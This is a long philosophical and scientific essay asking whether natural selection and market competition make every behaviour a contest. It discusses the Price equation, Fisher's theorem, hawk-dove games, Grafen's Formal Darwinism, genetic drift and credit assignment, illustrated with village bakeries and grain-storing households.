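# Do evolution and economic competition impose winning and losing on all behaviour?

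## The question and the three claims inside it

Natural selection is the process by which heritable variants spread or dwindle in a population because they leave different numbers of offspring. Economists and philosophers have applied the idea to firms, customs and habits of mind, since these also vary, and some last while others vanish. Some people conclude from this that everybody is a contestant, including people who never entered a contest, because whatever spreads wins and whatever dwindles loses. On this view, anyone who denies being a contestant has misunderstood their own situation. Critics of the argument mostly accept that the pressure exists, but they reject its account of agents.

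The owners of a family bakery in a village might want to bake good bread and go on living where they live. They keep accounts for tax purposes, but they have no profit target or plans for a second shop, and they would not know what to say if someone asked whether they were winning. A supermarket ten kilometres away sells bread at half their price. In what sense can the bakery win or lose?

### What selection requires

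In *Adaptation*, the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin (1978) based the theory of natural selection on three principles. Individuals differ. These differences are partly heritable, so offspring on average resemble their parents more than they resemble other individuals. Different variants leave different numbers of offspring, either immediately or in distant generations. Lewontin held that these three principles are necessary and together sufficient for evolutionary change by natural selection.

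Bakeries differ, and some of the differences affect which of them stay open. The condition of inheritance is harder to meet. Suppose that bakeries which ferment their dough for a full day close more often than others, and that newcomers to the trade pick a method at random. Closures remove some slow bakers every year and openings add more, so their share of the trade levels off. For that share to keep falling, newcomers must copy the bakers who lasted, as apprentices, children and imitators do. In *Cultural Selection*, the philosopher Tim Lewens describes such a mechanism, akin to natural selection, that works when observers learn from demonstrators. He also argues that one can explain how practices become well adapted without appealing to this mechanism.

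The three principles don't mention rivals. Darwin introduced them with a further principle, the struggle for existence. Lewontin points out that Darwin meant the phrase broadly, to include both two dogs struggling over scarce food and a plant struggling against drought at the edge of a desert. A bakery can therefore face selection even without competitors. If fuel becomes expensive enough, only bakeries with efficient ovens stay in business.

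Competition is narrower. It has no agreed definition, but the clear cases, such as war and rivalry between firms, share several features. The parties try out different strategies, which they think up or which arise by chance variation. Something is scarce, so one side's gain tends to be the other's loss. Both sides are agents, so a hailstorm that flattens one orchard and spares the next is not a competition between the orchards. The outcome depends on more than luck, unlike in a lottery, where no player is stronger than another. Finally, winning makes later wins easier, as when a supermarket that has taken a bakery's customers can negotiate a better price for flour the following year. The supermarket and the bakery fit this description well. Two neighbours who grow tomatoes for their own kitchens hardly fit it, though one variety of tomato may still replace the other along the street.

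### Scores, shares and aims

Chess and basketball have an explicit score, a measure of success that someone has set and the players can know. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen observes in *Précis of Games* that ordinary life seldom offers such clarity. The bakers have no explicit score, but each of their ways of working has an implicit one, which is the difference it makes to how far it persists or spreads, whether or not anyone measures that difference.

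Under this definition, the score belongs to a way of doing things, so a single bakery will have some practices that help it and some that hurt it. Its sourdough may draw customers from the next valley, while closing for all of August sends them to the supermarket. The score also depends on what a practice tends to cause, so if a lorry crashes through the shop front and ends the business, that is no evidence against sourdough. For the same reason, fitness means the *expected* number of offspring or copies that a type leaves. The equivalent for firms is expected survival and growth.

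Success on an implicit score can be absolute, which means surviving or growing at all, or relative, which means growing faster than others and so gaining share. If a region has 100 village bakeries and 100 chain outlets, and the bakeries increase by 1 per cent a year and the outlets by 5 per cent, then after twenty years it has about 122 bakeries and 265 outlets. The bakeries have grown in number, but their share of the total has fallen from a half to just under a third. More generally, if a type has share *p* and multiplies by *a* in each period while everything else multiplies by *b*, its next share is *pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*). That is below *p* whenever *a* is below *b*, however fast the type is growing.

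The converse also happens. Lewontin imagined a population of 100 insects with a limited food supply, one unit for each insect. A mutation doubles the number of eggs an insect lays without changing how efficiently it uses food. The mutants replace the old type, but the adult population stays at 100, and the only lasting effect is that twice as many young die before adulthood. If the mutation had instead doubled the efficiency with which the insects use food, the mutants would also have taken over, but the population would have risen to 200. Lewontin saw no way to predict whether either change would make the insects better adapted in general. Extra eggs give some insurance against a sudden cold spell, for example, but they also mean that more young can die in an epidemic.

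The bakers had a different aim. They can achieve it while their shop holds steady and loses market share to the chains multiplying around it, but they would fail at it if they tripled their sales and gained share by reheating frozen dough on an industrial estate. They still need some absolute success, because they can't bake without money for flour, and relative decline can threaten even that. Lewontin notes that a new form that reproduces faster on the same resources may drive a species extinct, even if the species is numerous and, in an absolute sense, well adapted. How much the bakers should worry therefore depends on whether the chains need the same customers, premises and staff.

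### Three things called optimization

People use "optimization" to mean a process that shapes things, an outside observer's description, or a way of deliberating. Much of the argument's apparent strength comes from switching between these meanings without acknowledging it.

Optimization, as a process, shapes something so that a quantity rises. If bakers copy whichever neighbour makes the best loaves, over generations they could arrive at recipes that suit the local flour without knowing why the recipes work. Selection does not guarantee a rise in any quantity that anyone cares about. When the insects that laid twice as many eggs took over their population, only the number of eggs and the number of early deaths rose.

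Optimization, as an outside description, means that an observer can predict behaviour by assuming that the agent maximizes some quantity, even though the agent may do no such calculation. This is usually called as-if maximization. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, find it in Armen Alchian's *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), a classic of economics. They read Alchian as saying that firms do not and cannot operate as rational profit maximizers, but that economists can still make useful predictions by modelling them as if they did.

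As a way of deliberating, optimization means working out which available action would make some quantity largest, and then taking that action. The bakers would be optimizers in this sense if they worked out the most profitable price for each loaf and charged it for that reason. They could still go bankrupt if they misjudged the demand for rye. A model that assumed they set prices this way could predict their prices tolerably well even if they never did.

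### The argument, step by step

No single author defends the whole argument. It is a reconstruction from several, with the claims in order of rising strength and the premises that connect them written out:

1. Ways of behaving vary, differ in how far they persist or spread, and pass from one bearer to another.
2. *Reach:* this is true of all behaviour, including behaviour that nobody regards as competitive.
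3. **First claim:** selection scores all behaviour.
4. *Convergence:* selection is strong enough, and conditions stay stable for long enough, that the survivors come close to the best available way of surviving.
5. **Second claim:** the survivors behave like optimizers.
6. *Authority:* the quantity that explains why an agent's ways have survived is also the quantity by which the agent should understand and choose its actions.
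7. **Third claim:** agents should understand themselves as optimizers.

Alchian makes the argument for markets, where he says results decide which firms survive, whatever their motives. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, extends it to organisms and organizations generally, whose fast inner aims are eventually checked by slow outer tests such as death and bankruptcy. The economist Robin Hanson (2021) takes it furthest in *On Evolved Values*, where he expects that with enough further evolution our descendants will know, directly and abstractly, that they simply value having more descendants. He allows that a person may not care much about winning "this evolutionary game", but says they must then accept that tendencies like theirs will make up a declining fraction of future behaviour.

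The reach premise is true if a score is defined as whatever difference a behaviour makes, since every behaviour then has a score, even if it is zero. But that definition makes the premise hard to use. Lewontin described the same problem in biology. Claiming that fitter individuals leave more offspring, and then defining the fitter as those who leave more offspring, explains nothing, since some individuals will always leave more than others by chance. He proposed studying the design problem and predicting the result in advance. For example, an engineer can work out which of two forms of zebra runs faster and so more easily escapes predators. Even that prediction holds only if predators are what limits the zebras and the faster form's longer legs bring no disadvantage elsewhere. Anyone who says that selection scores the bakers' August holiday similarly needs to explain how the holiday affects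 a bakery's survival and how the habit passes to other bakeries. There may be no such explanation for humming while kneading.

Convergence is the premise readers are most likely to assume without noticing. Alchian wrote that the market selects firms with positive profits, which he distinguished from maximum profits, because a firm need only do better than its actual competitors. Econlib's biographical entry *Armen A. Alchian* credits him with the stronger claim that surviving firms are those whose managers, by luck or by design, came close to maximizing profits. That claim follows from Alchian's own only if convergence holds. Gwern, who is sympathetic to the general picture, gives a reason to doubt that it holds for firms. Firms vary and undergo selection, but they cannot copy themselves as bacteria can, and a spin-off may lack whatever made its parent good. A village baker's daughter who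 opens a shop in the city can take the recipes with her, but not the regular customers or the cheap lease.

Living things are copied far more faithfully, but the conditions they face may not stay stable. Hanson argues that selection should favour beliefs and values that produce the same behaviour as accurate beliefs combined with a desire for many descendants, but only in the environments where the selection took place. That limit is central to the view of the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides (1992) in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*. They argue that an organism is an adaptation-executer, which runs dispositions that worked for its ancestors, and that selection cannot tailor its behaviour to the particular situation it now faces. On this view, the second claim can be true of a creature in its ancestral environment but false of the same creature elsewhere.

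Authority can mean two different things. The first is a claim about effectiveness, that agents that explicitly represent the selected quantity will outdo agents that do not, so selection will eventually produce agents that think in those terms. This is Hanson's version, and it is a forecast. He calls it one of the most disturbing theoretical predictions he knows, and he describes the values of present-day humans as a mess of opaque habits and desires. Neither remark amounts to advising a baker today to think like a maximizer. The second is a claim about reasons, that an agent has grounds to pursue something because selection favours it. No amount of evidence about market share can establish this. An explanation of why village bakeries still exist need not be any baker's reason for baking, and bakers can believe every figure about the growth of the chains and still ask what the figures have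 to do with how long the dough should rest.

Philosophers object mainly to this step. Nguyen warns that people who expect life to be scored as clearly as a game may let a simplified measure replace what they valued. In *After Orthogonality* (2026), an essay on ethics and AI in The Gradient, Peli Grietzer argues that rational people align their actions with practices rather than directing them at final goals. Practices are shared activities, such as mathematics or friendship, that have their own standards for doing them well. The village family's baking could plausibly count as one. Grietzer still includes social and natural selection among the pressures that a way of valuing has to withstand, so he grants much of the first claim while rejecting the third.

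## How selection scores behaviour when nobody keeps score

The best support for the claim that selection scores all behaviour comes from counting successors. The count shows which ways of behaving gained share and which lost it, even if nobody in the population wants anything or competes with anyone. George Price, an American who took up population genetics in London in the late 1960s, found a general equation for such counts.

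### The Price equation

Imagine a valley with 100 households. Fifty store enough grain for two winters and fifty store enough for one. Each new household descends from a single old one and stores as much as that household did. The households that store for two winters leave 2.2 successors on average, and the others leave 1.8. The next generation therefore has 110 households that store for two winters and 90 that store for one, so the share storing for two winters has risen from 50 to 55 per cent.

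Price's equation splits any such change into two parts:

Δ*Z* = [Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)] / *W*

*z* is any measurable trait of a parent, *Z* is its average across the population, and Δ*Z* is the change in that average from one generation to the next. In a common application, which *The Price equation program* (2018) sets out, *z* is 1 for one type and 0 for the other, so *Z* is the first type's share of the population. A parent leaves *w* offspring, and *W* is the average of *w*, which is 2 in the valley.

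Cov(*w*, *z*) is the covariance between offspring and trait. It is the average, across households, of each household's distance from the mean in *w* multiplied by its distance from the mean in *z*. A household with the larger store is 0.5 above the mean in *z* and typically 0.2 above it in *w*, which gives a product of 0.1. A household with the smaller store is 0.5 below and typically 0.2 below, which also gives 0.1. The covariance is therefore 0.1, and dividing it by *W* gives 0.05, the five points that the habit gained. Biologists attribute this part of the change to selection.

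The other term, E(*w*Δ*z*), covers changes between parent and offspring. For each parent, Δ*z* is the difference between its own trait and the average among its descendants, and the equation weights this by the number of descendants. As long as children keep the habit, the term is zero. If one in ten of the new households from grain-storing families gives it up, the term becomes 0.5 × 2.2 × (−0.1) = −0.11. This takes away 5.5 points, and the habit's share falls to 49.5 per cent even though the families that practise it still leave more successors than their neighbours. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (2011) analyses traits at a balance between improvement by selection and decay in transmission. The valley reaches that balance when one in eleven of these new households drops the habit.

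Like the village bakeries beside the chains, the households with the smaller store lost share even though they grew in number, from 50 to 90. If the valley could have fed only 100 households, the same ratio would have left 55 with the larger store and 45 with the smaller. The households with the smaller store would then have fallen in number as well as share, but the equation would still give the same five-point change in share.

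Price wrote that the mathematics of his equation applies "not only to genetical selection but to selection in general", as Steven Frank quotes him in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012). Frank's derivation needs only two sets of things and a rule that assigns each member of the later set to one or more members of the earlier one. *Chemical Heredity as Group Selection at the Molecular Level* (2018) reports that Price also separated selection from reproduction and heredity, so the idea can apply to collections of inanimate objects. The equation could also be applied to bakeries without the bakers needing to know about it. One could list the bakeries open in a region in 2000 and those open in 2020, assign each later bakery to the earlier one whose methods it took over, and calculate a covariance for slow fermentation or for the August holiday.

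This is a strong argument for the first claim, but its generality is also a weakness. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield complained in a 2011 book that the equation is the mathematical equivalent of a tautology and fools people into thinking they have built a model. Matthijs van Veelen and colleagues compared it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that a team should always score one more goal than its opponent. Frank, who believes he was the first to call the equation a mathematical tautology, did not mean it as an insult. He replies that much of mathematics rewrites one expression as an equivalent one, and that this is useful if it makes further derivations easier or reveals relations that were hard to see.

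Frank's defence of the equation works, but it does less to prove that everybody is a contestant, because an identity that yields a score for every trait gives no information about any particular one. The covariance also need not reflect a cause. If the families with two winters' grain also happen to farm the best soil, the calculation gives 0.1 even if the extra grain rots untouched. Measuring the habit's effect would require comparing families on similar soil.

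### Fast standards and a slow test

Families decide how much grain to store by custom, by what their grandparents said about hungry years, and by the size of the barn, not by estimating covariances. Gwern's account of two nested levels explains how selection can still act on such decisions. The inner level consists of quick ways of deciding that follow their own standards, such as a baker tasting the crumb or a company counting its daily users. The outer level is a test that is slow but hard to cheat. A company may use whatever internal measures it likes, but they must eventually lead to profits.

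The outer test carries very little information. Gwern asks readers to imagine running a business whose only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Suppose the village bakers have made just twenty yes-or-no decisions, about matters such as the length of fermentation, the August closure and the second oven. These allow more than a million combinations. The family would learn only whether the bakery went bankrupt, perhaps after thirty years, and if it did, they still could not tell which decisions had ruined them or whether a new ring road had done it.

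Across thousands of bakeries, helpful decisions will be more common among those that survive and harmful ones among those that close. This covariance between decisions and survival exists whether or not anyone looks for it. Gwern calls learning this way horrifically expensive and slow, and it depends on reliable copying, which he doubts firms can manage.

The inner standards are useful because they give fast feedback. In one of Gwern's examples, researchers at the AI company DeepMind deliberately built both levels when they trained a population of 30 programs to play capture-the-flag in a version of the video game *Quake*. Within a match, each program learned from points it received for events such as taking a flag. Learning from wins and losses alone would have been far too slow, since a match contains thousands of actions and yields only one result. But points can mislead, because a program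 may collect plenty of them on its own while its team loses. After each set of matches, the researchers therefore replaced weak programs with altered copies of stronger ones. The alterations included changes to how many points a program received for each event, so winning shaped the rewards from which the programs learned.

Gwern suggests that pain brings something like the outer test inside the body. His evidence includes the work of the physician Paul Brand, who treated patients who had lost the ability to feel pain through leprosy or diabetes. Brand's team made them gloves and socks that gave a warning when heat or pressure became dangerous, but patients ignored the warning whenever stopping was inconvenient. When the team added electric shocks, some patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing and switched it on again. People cannot switch off real pain this way, so they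 cannot easily override it when it interferes with their plans. The story illustrates Gwern's conjecture about why pain hurts but does not prove it. It does show how an inner standard can fail when the person it is meant to restrain can dismiss it.

A test of this sort limits conduct without prescribing it. The bakers can keep tasting the crumb as long as enough people buy the bread. Under the same condition, a rival can keep baking to please his late father, and another can keep following a spreadsheet. Whether any of them comes to aim at survival itself is a separate question. A business can also go on for a long time before it fails the test. Gwern's example is the American retailer Sears, which he says may take decades to die. A visitor during those decades would have found managers, targets and habits in good working order, even though the company was on its way to failing the outer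 test.

### Is "the fittest survive" empty?

Lewontin answered the charge that "the fittest survive" is circular by predicting success from an organism's design. In 1979 the philosophers Susan Mills and John Beatty proposed defining fitness itself as a propensity, or disposition, to leave a certain number of offspring in a certain environment. The actual number may be higher or lower.

A weighted coin has a propensity in this sense. Suppose its shape gives it a 55 per cent chance of landing heads. Heads will still come up less often than tails in about one in four runs of ten tosses, but in fewer than one in a thousand runs of a thousand tosses. The coin's shape helps explain the results, and we don't have to define the bias by the results. When luck of this kind changes the make-up of a population, biologists call it random drift.

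The propensity view removes the circularity, because the fitter type can now lose. But the slogan is still not a discovery, because it is close to a truth about probability: a type with better prospects will probably do better, just as a coin biased towards heads will probably land heads more often. The claims that can be wrong are specific ones, such as the claim that storing enough grain for a second winter improves a family's prospects in this valley, given how often the harvest fails and how many rats there are.

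Ten years later, Mills, by then publishing as Finsen, and Beatty criticised their own proposal. Among other things, they asked why fitness should concern offspring in the next generation and not some later one. The choice can change which kind of family counts as fitter. Suppose one kind leaves two successor families after ten years, and each of those leaves two more ten years later, while another kind leaves three after twenty years. The second kind leaves more immediate successors per family, but after twenty years each family of the first kind has four descendant families and each family of the second kind has three.

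Millstein (2016), in *Probability in Biology*, defends the propensity view and defines fitness as a propensity to survive and reproduce in a particular environment and population over a specified number of generations. Lutz Fromhage and Alasdair Houston (2022), in *Biological adaptation in light of the Lewontin–Williams (a)symmetry*, prefer to weight each offspring by its expected contribution to the future gene pool. An offspring born into a small population then counts for more, because it makes up a larger share of that population. They also explain that if a variant is called fit because it increased, fitness predicts change infallibly but no longer explains it or provides a standard by which a trait could improve.

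### Does selection maximize anything?

A process that keeps the higher scorers can still fail to raise the score. A simple game, which grew out of work by the biologist John Maynard Smith and Price in the 1970s, shows how this happens.

Pairs of households in the valley dispute strips of pasture. A hawk household fights until it wins or gets hurt. A dove household makes threats but withdraws if the other side fights. Winning the pasture gains a household 2 successors, and an injury loses it 4. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0. When two doves meet, they average 1 each. When two hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the pasture or being injured, so each averages (2 − 4) / 2 = −1.

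If everyone is a dove, everyone averages 1, and a single hawk among them gets 2. Hawks therefore spread, but then they meet one another more often. When a fraction *h* of the households are hawks, a hawk averages 2 − 3*h* and a dove averages 1 − *h*. Both average 0.5 when *h* is one half. Above one half hawks do worse than doves, and below it they do better, so the population returns to an even mix after any small disturbance. At that mix no household could do better by switching alone, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Yet the average payoff across all households is 1 − 2*h*², which falls with every hawk added, so selection lowers it from 1 in a valley of doves to 0.5 at the even mix.

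The result seems to conflict with a famous theorem. In 1930 the English statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher published what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection, which states that fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Because a variance can never be negative, the theorem appears to prove that average fitness can never fall. The grain-storing valley fits the theorem well. Each type differs from the average fitness of 2 by 0.2, so the variance is 0.04. The version of the theorem for separate generations divides the variance by the average fitness, which gives an expected increase of 0.02. The new average is indeed 2.02, since 55 per cent of households now average 2.2 successors and 45 per cent average 1.8.

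The theorem does not guarantee that the average number of successors will rise, as the hawk example shows. If each household leaves one successor plus one more for each unit of payoff, then with 10 per cent hawks, a hawk household leaves 2.7 successors on average, a dove household leaves 1.9, and the overall average is 1.98. A generation later, 13.6 per cent of households are hawks. If hawks still left 2.7 successors and doves 1.9, the overall average would have risen by 0.029, which is the variance between the two types' averages divided by the overall average. Instead it has fallen by 0.017, because both types now meet more hawks.

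Fisher's theorem concerns only that hypothetical rise, the change in average fitness that would follow if each gene kept the average effect on fitness it had at the start. Price proposed this reading in 1972. It makes the theorem exactly true, whereas earlier readers had thought the theorem approximate at best. Price at first described the hypothetical rise as the part of the change due to natural selection. The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects that description in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*. Selection made the hawks more common, which reduced everyone's returns, so selection caused the fall as well as the rise. Samir Okasha, another philosopher, suggested reading the theorem as a statement about selection in a constant environment. Birch answers that wherever fitness depends on how common the types are, selection itself changes the environment, so the environment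 can never be constant.

Birch separates four claims that people may have in mind when they say that selection maximizes fitness. Each of them fails somewhere.

| Claim | A case in which it fails |
|---|---|
| A population is stable only where its average fitness is at a maximum | An even mix of hawks and doves |
| Selection moves a changing population towards higher average fitness | Hawks spreading among doves |
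| A population is stable only when every individual has the best traits open to it | Sickle-cell anaemia |
| Selection moves a changing population towards that state | Three types that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors |

The sickle-cell case depends on how sexual inheritance works. People with one copy of the sickle-cell gene resist malaria, people with two copies develop anaemia, and people with none lack the protection. Suppose everyone in a malarial region started with one copy, the best available genotype. On average, a quarter of their children would have two copies and another quarter would have none. The population settles at a mix that keeps producing sick children, and selection holds it there. Selection can keep average fitness below its possible maximum even without interactions between individuals or a special gene like this one. Birch cites a 1964 model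 by Patrick Moran in which fitness depends on two genes together and average fitness declines under selection alone.

The most ambitious attempt to defend a general principle is the Formal Darwinism project of the Oxford biologist Alan Grafen. He asked whether individuals end up behaving as if each were trying to maximize its own fitness, and set aside the population's average. Economists describe a rational chooser by listing the available options and the quantity the chooser maximizes. Grafen proved connections between this kind of description and the Price equation. If every individual has the best option on the list, there are no differences in fitness for selection to act on, and no option on the list would spread if it appeared. The converse also holds. If all individuals fall equally short, selection has nothing to act on yet, but a better option would spread if it arose. If individuals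 differ in how well they do, each gene changes in frequency according to its covariance with fitness. Grafen regards these links as a secure logical foundation for the common assumption that organisms act as if maximizing fitness. He later extended them to social behaviour by using inclusive fitness, which adds an individual's effects on its relatives.

Birch accepts Grafen's proofs but disputes what they establish. The population of carriers satisfies Grafen's conditions in its first generation, since everyone is equally fit and no better option exists, but it does not remain all carriers in the second. The stable mix of carriers and non-carriers does not satisfy the conditions. Evolution therefore need not stop at the point Grafen identified. The links also leave open whether successive changes add up to an improvement or form a cycle. Grafen's original proofs assume that there is no mutation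 and that an individual's fitness does not depend on how common its type is. The second assumption excludes the hawks and doves.

Grafen had raised the difficult genetic cases himself. In *The formal darwinism project in outline* (2014), a response to commentaries that appeared before Birch's review, he admits that he somewhat oversold the project, particularly on whether it covers all organic design, but he rejects every charge of substantive technical error. The commentators had disagreed among themselves. Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, said they were broadly sympathetic to the project's aims. Sarkar, in *Formal Darwinism*, argued that when fitness depends on the frequency of types, average fitness is typically not maximized, and that it is implausible that anything closely related to fitness is either.

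Fromhage and Houston have since made a better case for Grafen's side, based on long-run evolution. Adaptation may suffer for a while when a gene spreads at its bearer's expense or when sexual reproduction breaks up a good combination of genes. But complex organs take many genes and a long time to build, and most genes in a body benefit when the body does well. Simulations suggest that these genes tend to prevail under realistic genetic assumptions. A changing environment need not undo the improvements, since a predator benefits from sharp eyes whether the climate warms or cools. Well-made eyes are evidence that such improvements have accumulated.

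Birch accepts that some traits, such as eyes, come close to the best available. He argues that biologists should infer from such a trait that the right conditions held in its past, such as steady selection over a long period and genes flexible enough to respond, and then look for evidence of them. He objects to assuming the same of other traits without checking. His objection seems right, and it applies more strongly to the valley's grain stores than to eyes, because nobody has shown that such conditions held for the stores. Fromhage and Houston's version also leaves the result for hawks and doves unchanged, because it counts a species' current traits as part of the environment to which its members adapt. In the even mix, each household does as well as it can given what the others do, but together they do half as well as they could.

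### Scores that depend on other players

In *Darwinian Selection and Non-existence of Nash Equilibria*, Eriksson and Jensen of Imperial College London went a step further by giving simulated agents an explicit score. Their network held up to 1,024 agents, each of which produced a 0 or a 1 at every step and had another agent assigned as its opponent. If the two signals matched, the agent gained a point and its opponent lost one. If they differed, the points went the other way. The game resembles guessing which hand holds a coin, except that a fixed random rule determined each agent's signal from what other agents in the network had just produced. After a round of up to 10,000 steps, the agent with the lowest average score was replaced by a new one with a random rule and a random opponent.

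The longest-lived agents had average scores close to zero, rather than the highest scores. There were fewer heavy losers, but also somewhat fewer big winners, than in a version where Eriksson and Jensen removed agents at random. Every point that an agent won was a point that a partner lost. An agent that won too much left its partners with the lowest scores, so they were removed, and it then had to face strangers against whom its rule might do badly. Agents that roughly broke even kept their partners and avoided being removed themselves.

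The design favours this outcome in some ways. One agent's gain was always another's loss, and high scorers left no extra copies of themselves, so the simulation measured how long agents lasted and not how far their type could spread. A supermarket that ruins a bakery may use the profits to open a second branch, but no agent in the network could expand like this. Within those limits, the programmers' points decided who left each round, but piling up points was a poor way to stay for many rounds. How long an agent lasted depended on how its winning affected the agents around it.

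It also depended on partners the agent had yet to meet, and nobody could identify those from a tally of past points. Frank's account of the Price equation explains why this difficulty is general. A modeller can start with the fitness of each type and work out the next population, as with the grain stores, where the figures of 2.2 and 1.8 came first. An observer of a real population doesn't have such figures in advance and has to work backwards from the population before and after, so the answer describes a period that is over. The equation alone does not contain enough information to follow a population through several rounds, because selection in one round may change what each type can expect in the next. In the valley, hawks gained nearly 2 from every dispute when they were rare but can expect only 0.5 once they make up half the population, so a family of hawks that relied on its ancestors'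 records would overestimate its prospects.

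## Behaviour that selection does not reach

Every behaviour has an implicit score by definition, but many of those scores could be zero, or so small that chance outweighs their effect. The first claim becomes worth disputing when it means that selection, rather than something else, determines which behaviours spread. Population geneticists have calculated how large an advantage must be for selection to have this effect.

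### Luck and the size of the population

Suppose a mutation arises in one member of a population of organisms that each have a single copy of every gene. Carriers leave on average 1 + *s* offspring for every one that other members leave. In the end the mutation either disappears or spreads to the whole population, which geneticists call fixation. Joshi, Halder and colleagues (2026), in *Fixation Probabilities of Mutant Alleles in an Ecological Context*, start from the standard formula for the probability of fixation. For a population of constant size it comes to

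(1 − e^(−2*s*)) / (1 − e^(−2*Ns*))

*N* is the effective population size, the size of an idealised population in which luck would play as large a part as it does in the real one. It is usually smaller than the headcount, because some members never breed and numbers occasionally crash. In this form the formula treats the two as equal. With *N* = 10,000 it gives these results:

| Effect of the mutation on offspring | Chance of fixation |
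|---|---|
| 0.005% fewer | 0.6 in 10,000 |
| None | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.0005% more | 1.05 in 10,000 |
| 0.005% more | 1.6 in 10,000 |
| 1% more | 198 in 10,000 |

A mutation with no effect has one chance in 10,000 of taking over, because every member alive today is equally likely to be the one whose copy of the gene eventually does. Advantages below about 1/(2*N*), which is 0.005 per cent here, hardly improve those odds, so geneticists call such mutations effectively neutral. The boundary is gradual, and it applies to harmful mutations too. A mutation that does 0.005 per cent of harm still takes over more than half as often as one with no effect.

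A new mutation that confers a 1 per cent advantage disappears about 98 per cent of the time, even though that advantage is 200 times the border value. Most of these losses come in the first few generations. In the standard model, a lone carrier has a 36.4 per cent chance of leaving no offspring, against 36.8 per cent for a member without the mutation. A larger population doesn't help, since the mutation still starts as a single copy. But once there are 200 carriers, the mutation has about a 98 per cent chance of spreading to the whole population.

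The point at which an advantage becomes too small for selection to act on can also change. Joshi and colleagues studied mutations that change how many individuals the environment can support, such as one that makes a microbe release a substance that frees nutrients for all its neighbours. If the population grows as such a mutation spreads, luck matters less, and a mutation whose advantage would otherwise be effectively neutral can have a much better chance of spreading to the whole population. Growth matters most while the mutation is still rare, because luck is most likely to eliminate it then.

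Village bakeries are few, so luck should matter a great deal to them. Suppose that closing for August raises a bakery's chance of failing within ten years from 10 to 10.5 per cent. If 50 bakeries close for August and 50 stay open, luck alone will typically shift the gap between the two groups' failure rates by about six percentage points either way, which is twelve times the effect of the holiday. Each group would need about 7,400 bakeries for the typical effect of luck to be as small as that of the holiday.

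Luck may also explain much of the variation within living species. *Molecular Population Genetics* (Casillas and Barbadilla, 2017) describes the neutral theory that Motoo Kimura proposed in the late 1960s. Selection quickly removes very harmful mutations and spreads helpful ones to the whole population, so on Kimura's view most of the remaining variation is neutral. Neutral changes still accumulate by chance. If each of *N* organisms produces neutral mutations at a rate *μ*, then *Nμ* new ones appear in each generation, and each has a 1/*N* chance of spreading to the whole population. The two *N*s cancel, so neutral mutations become fixed at the rate *μ* without selection, whatever the population's size.

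### Traits that ride along

Later work on fruit flies counted against Kimura's theory, but it revealed another way for a trait to spread without being useful. Geneticists found very little variation in parts of the genome where recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes, is rare. As Casillas and Barbadilla explain, they attributed this to hitchhiking. When a helpful mutation spreads, nearby variants on the same chromosome spread with it, and rare recombination means they are seldom separated from it. Selection therefore shaped variation more than Kimura allowed, although the hitchhiking variants themselves contributed no advantage.

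Habits can also hitchhike, spreading because people copy them along with a useful skill. If a baker hums while kneading, and apprentices who come to learn her sourdough pick up the humming, it will spread with the bread. Humming would then covary positively with success without contributing to it.

Other traits are by-products of the way an organism is built. In 1979 Lewontin and the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould compared such traits to spandrels, the triangular spaces that appear when a builder sets a dome on rounded arches. The builder needs the arches to hold up the dome, and the spandrels come with them, though artists may then fill them with mosaics.

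*Three Kinds of Adaptationism* (Godfrey-Smith 2001) treats their paper as a challenge to two positions. Empirical adaptationism is the claim that selection is so powerful and widespread that one can mostly predict and explain the results of evolution from selection alone. Methodological adaptationism is the advice that biologists should approach an organism by looking for good design. Neither implies the other. A biologist might look for an adaptive explanation of every trait and still conclude that many traits have none, since the way a trait falls short of the best design can give clues to what else shaped it. Another might consider selection the dominant force but invoke it only after other explanations had failed. Godfrey-Smith suggests that George Williams, who called adaptation a "special and onerous" concept, may have thought this way.

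If the claim that selection acts for or against all behaviour is about which behaviour spreads, it is empirical adaptationism extended to customs and firms. Showing that adaptive questions have been fruitful is not enough to support it. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that asking what an organ is for had driven every advance in physiology. Even if he was right, that is only a reason to ask what an August holiday does for a bakery, and it may do nothing. Gould and Lewontin also warned that the method encourages researchers to replace each failed adaptive explanation with another, because they expect every trait to be useful.

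A more modest position, which Godfrey-Smith calls explanatory adaptationism, holds that the apparent design of living things is the great puzzle of biology and that only selection solves it. Selection could then be the most important force in evolution even if it were rare. Godfrey-Smith conjectures that Richard Dawkins holds this view, since Dawkins is untroubled by the neutral theory. Even if selection explained only 1 per cent of molecular change, Dawkins would consider that the 1 per cent that matters. This may be a good defence of Darwin, but anyone who adopts it can no longer claim that evolution imposes winning and losing on all behaviour.

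Empirical adaptationism can be tested. Orzack and Sober proposed comparing models that contain only selection with models that contain every known evolutionary force. If the simpler models predict about as well in the great majority of cases, that supports adaptationism. Godfrey-Smith would also compare the selection models with equally simple models based on something else, such as drift, because those might predict just as well. For the bakeries, the selection model would use the effects of habits on survival to predict which ones spread, while the rival model would use only who learned the trade from whom.

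### One bit per bankruptcy

Gwern counts a firm's survival or bankruptcy as a single bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. In a large firm, that one bit has to serve as feedback on millions or billions of decisions. Working out which decisions deserve the credit or blame is called the credit assignment problem.

Finding the right combination of a million independent yes-or-no decisions would take at least a million bits of information. A firm's survival or failure supplies at most one bit, so selection would need at least a million firms, even if luck played no part. Most outcomes supply less than one bit. If one firm in ten fails, learning whether a particular firm failed yields about 0.47 bits on average, because survival was likely anyway.

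Gwern compares this with a program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained to play the video game Pong. In Karpathy's example, the program plays 100 games of 200 decisions each and wins 12. It then becomes slightly more likely to repeat each of the 2,400 decisions from the games it won, and slightly less likely to repeat the 17,600 from the games it lost, including the good ones. These errors average out over many games, and after roughly 200,000 the program was slightly better than its opponent. A bakery succeeds or fails only once, and its customers and competitors change in the meantime, so bakers rely on faster signs, such as the number of loaves left unsold each evening.

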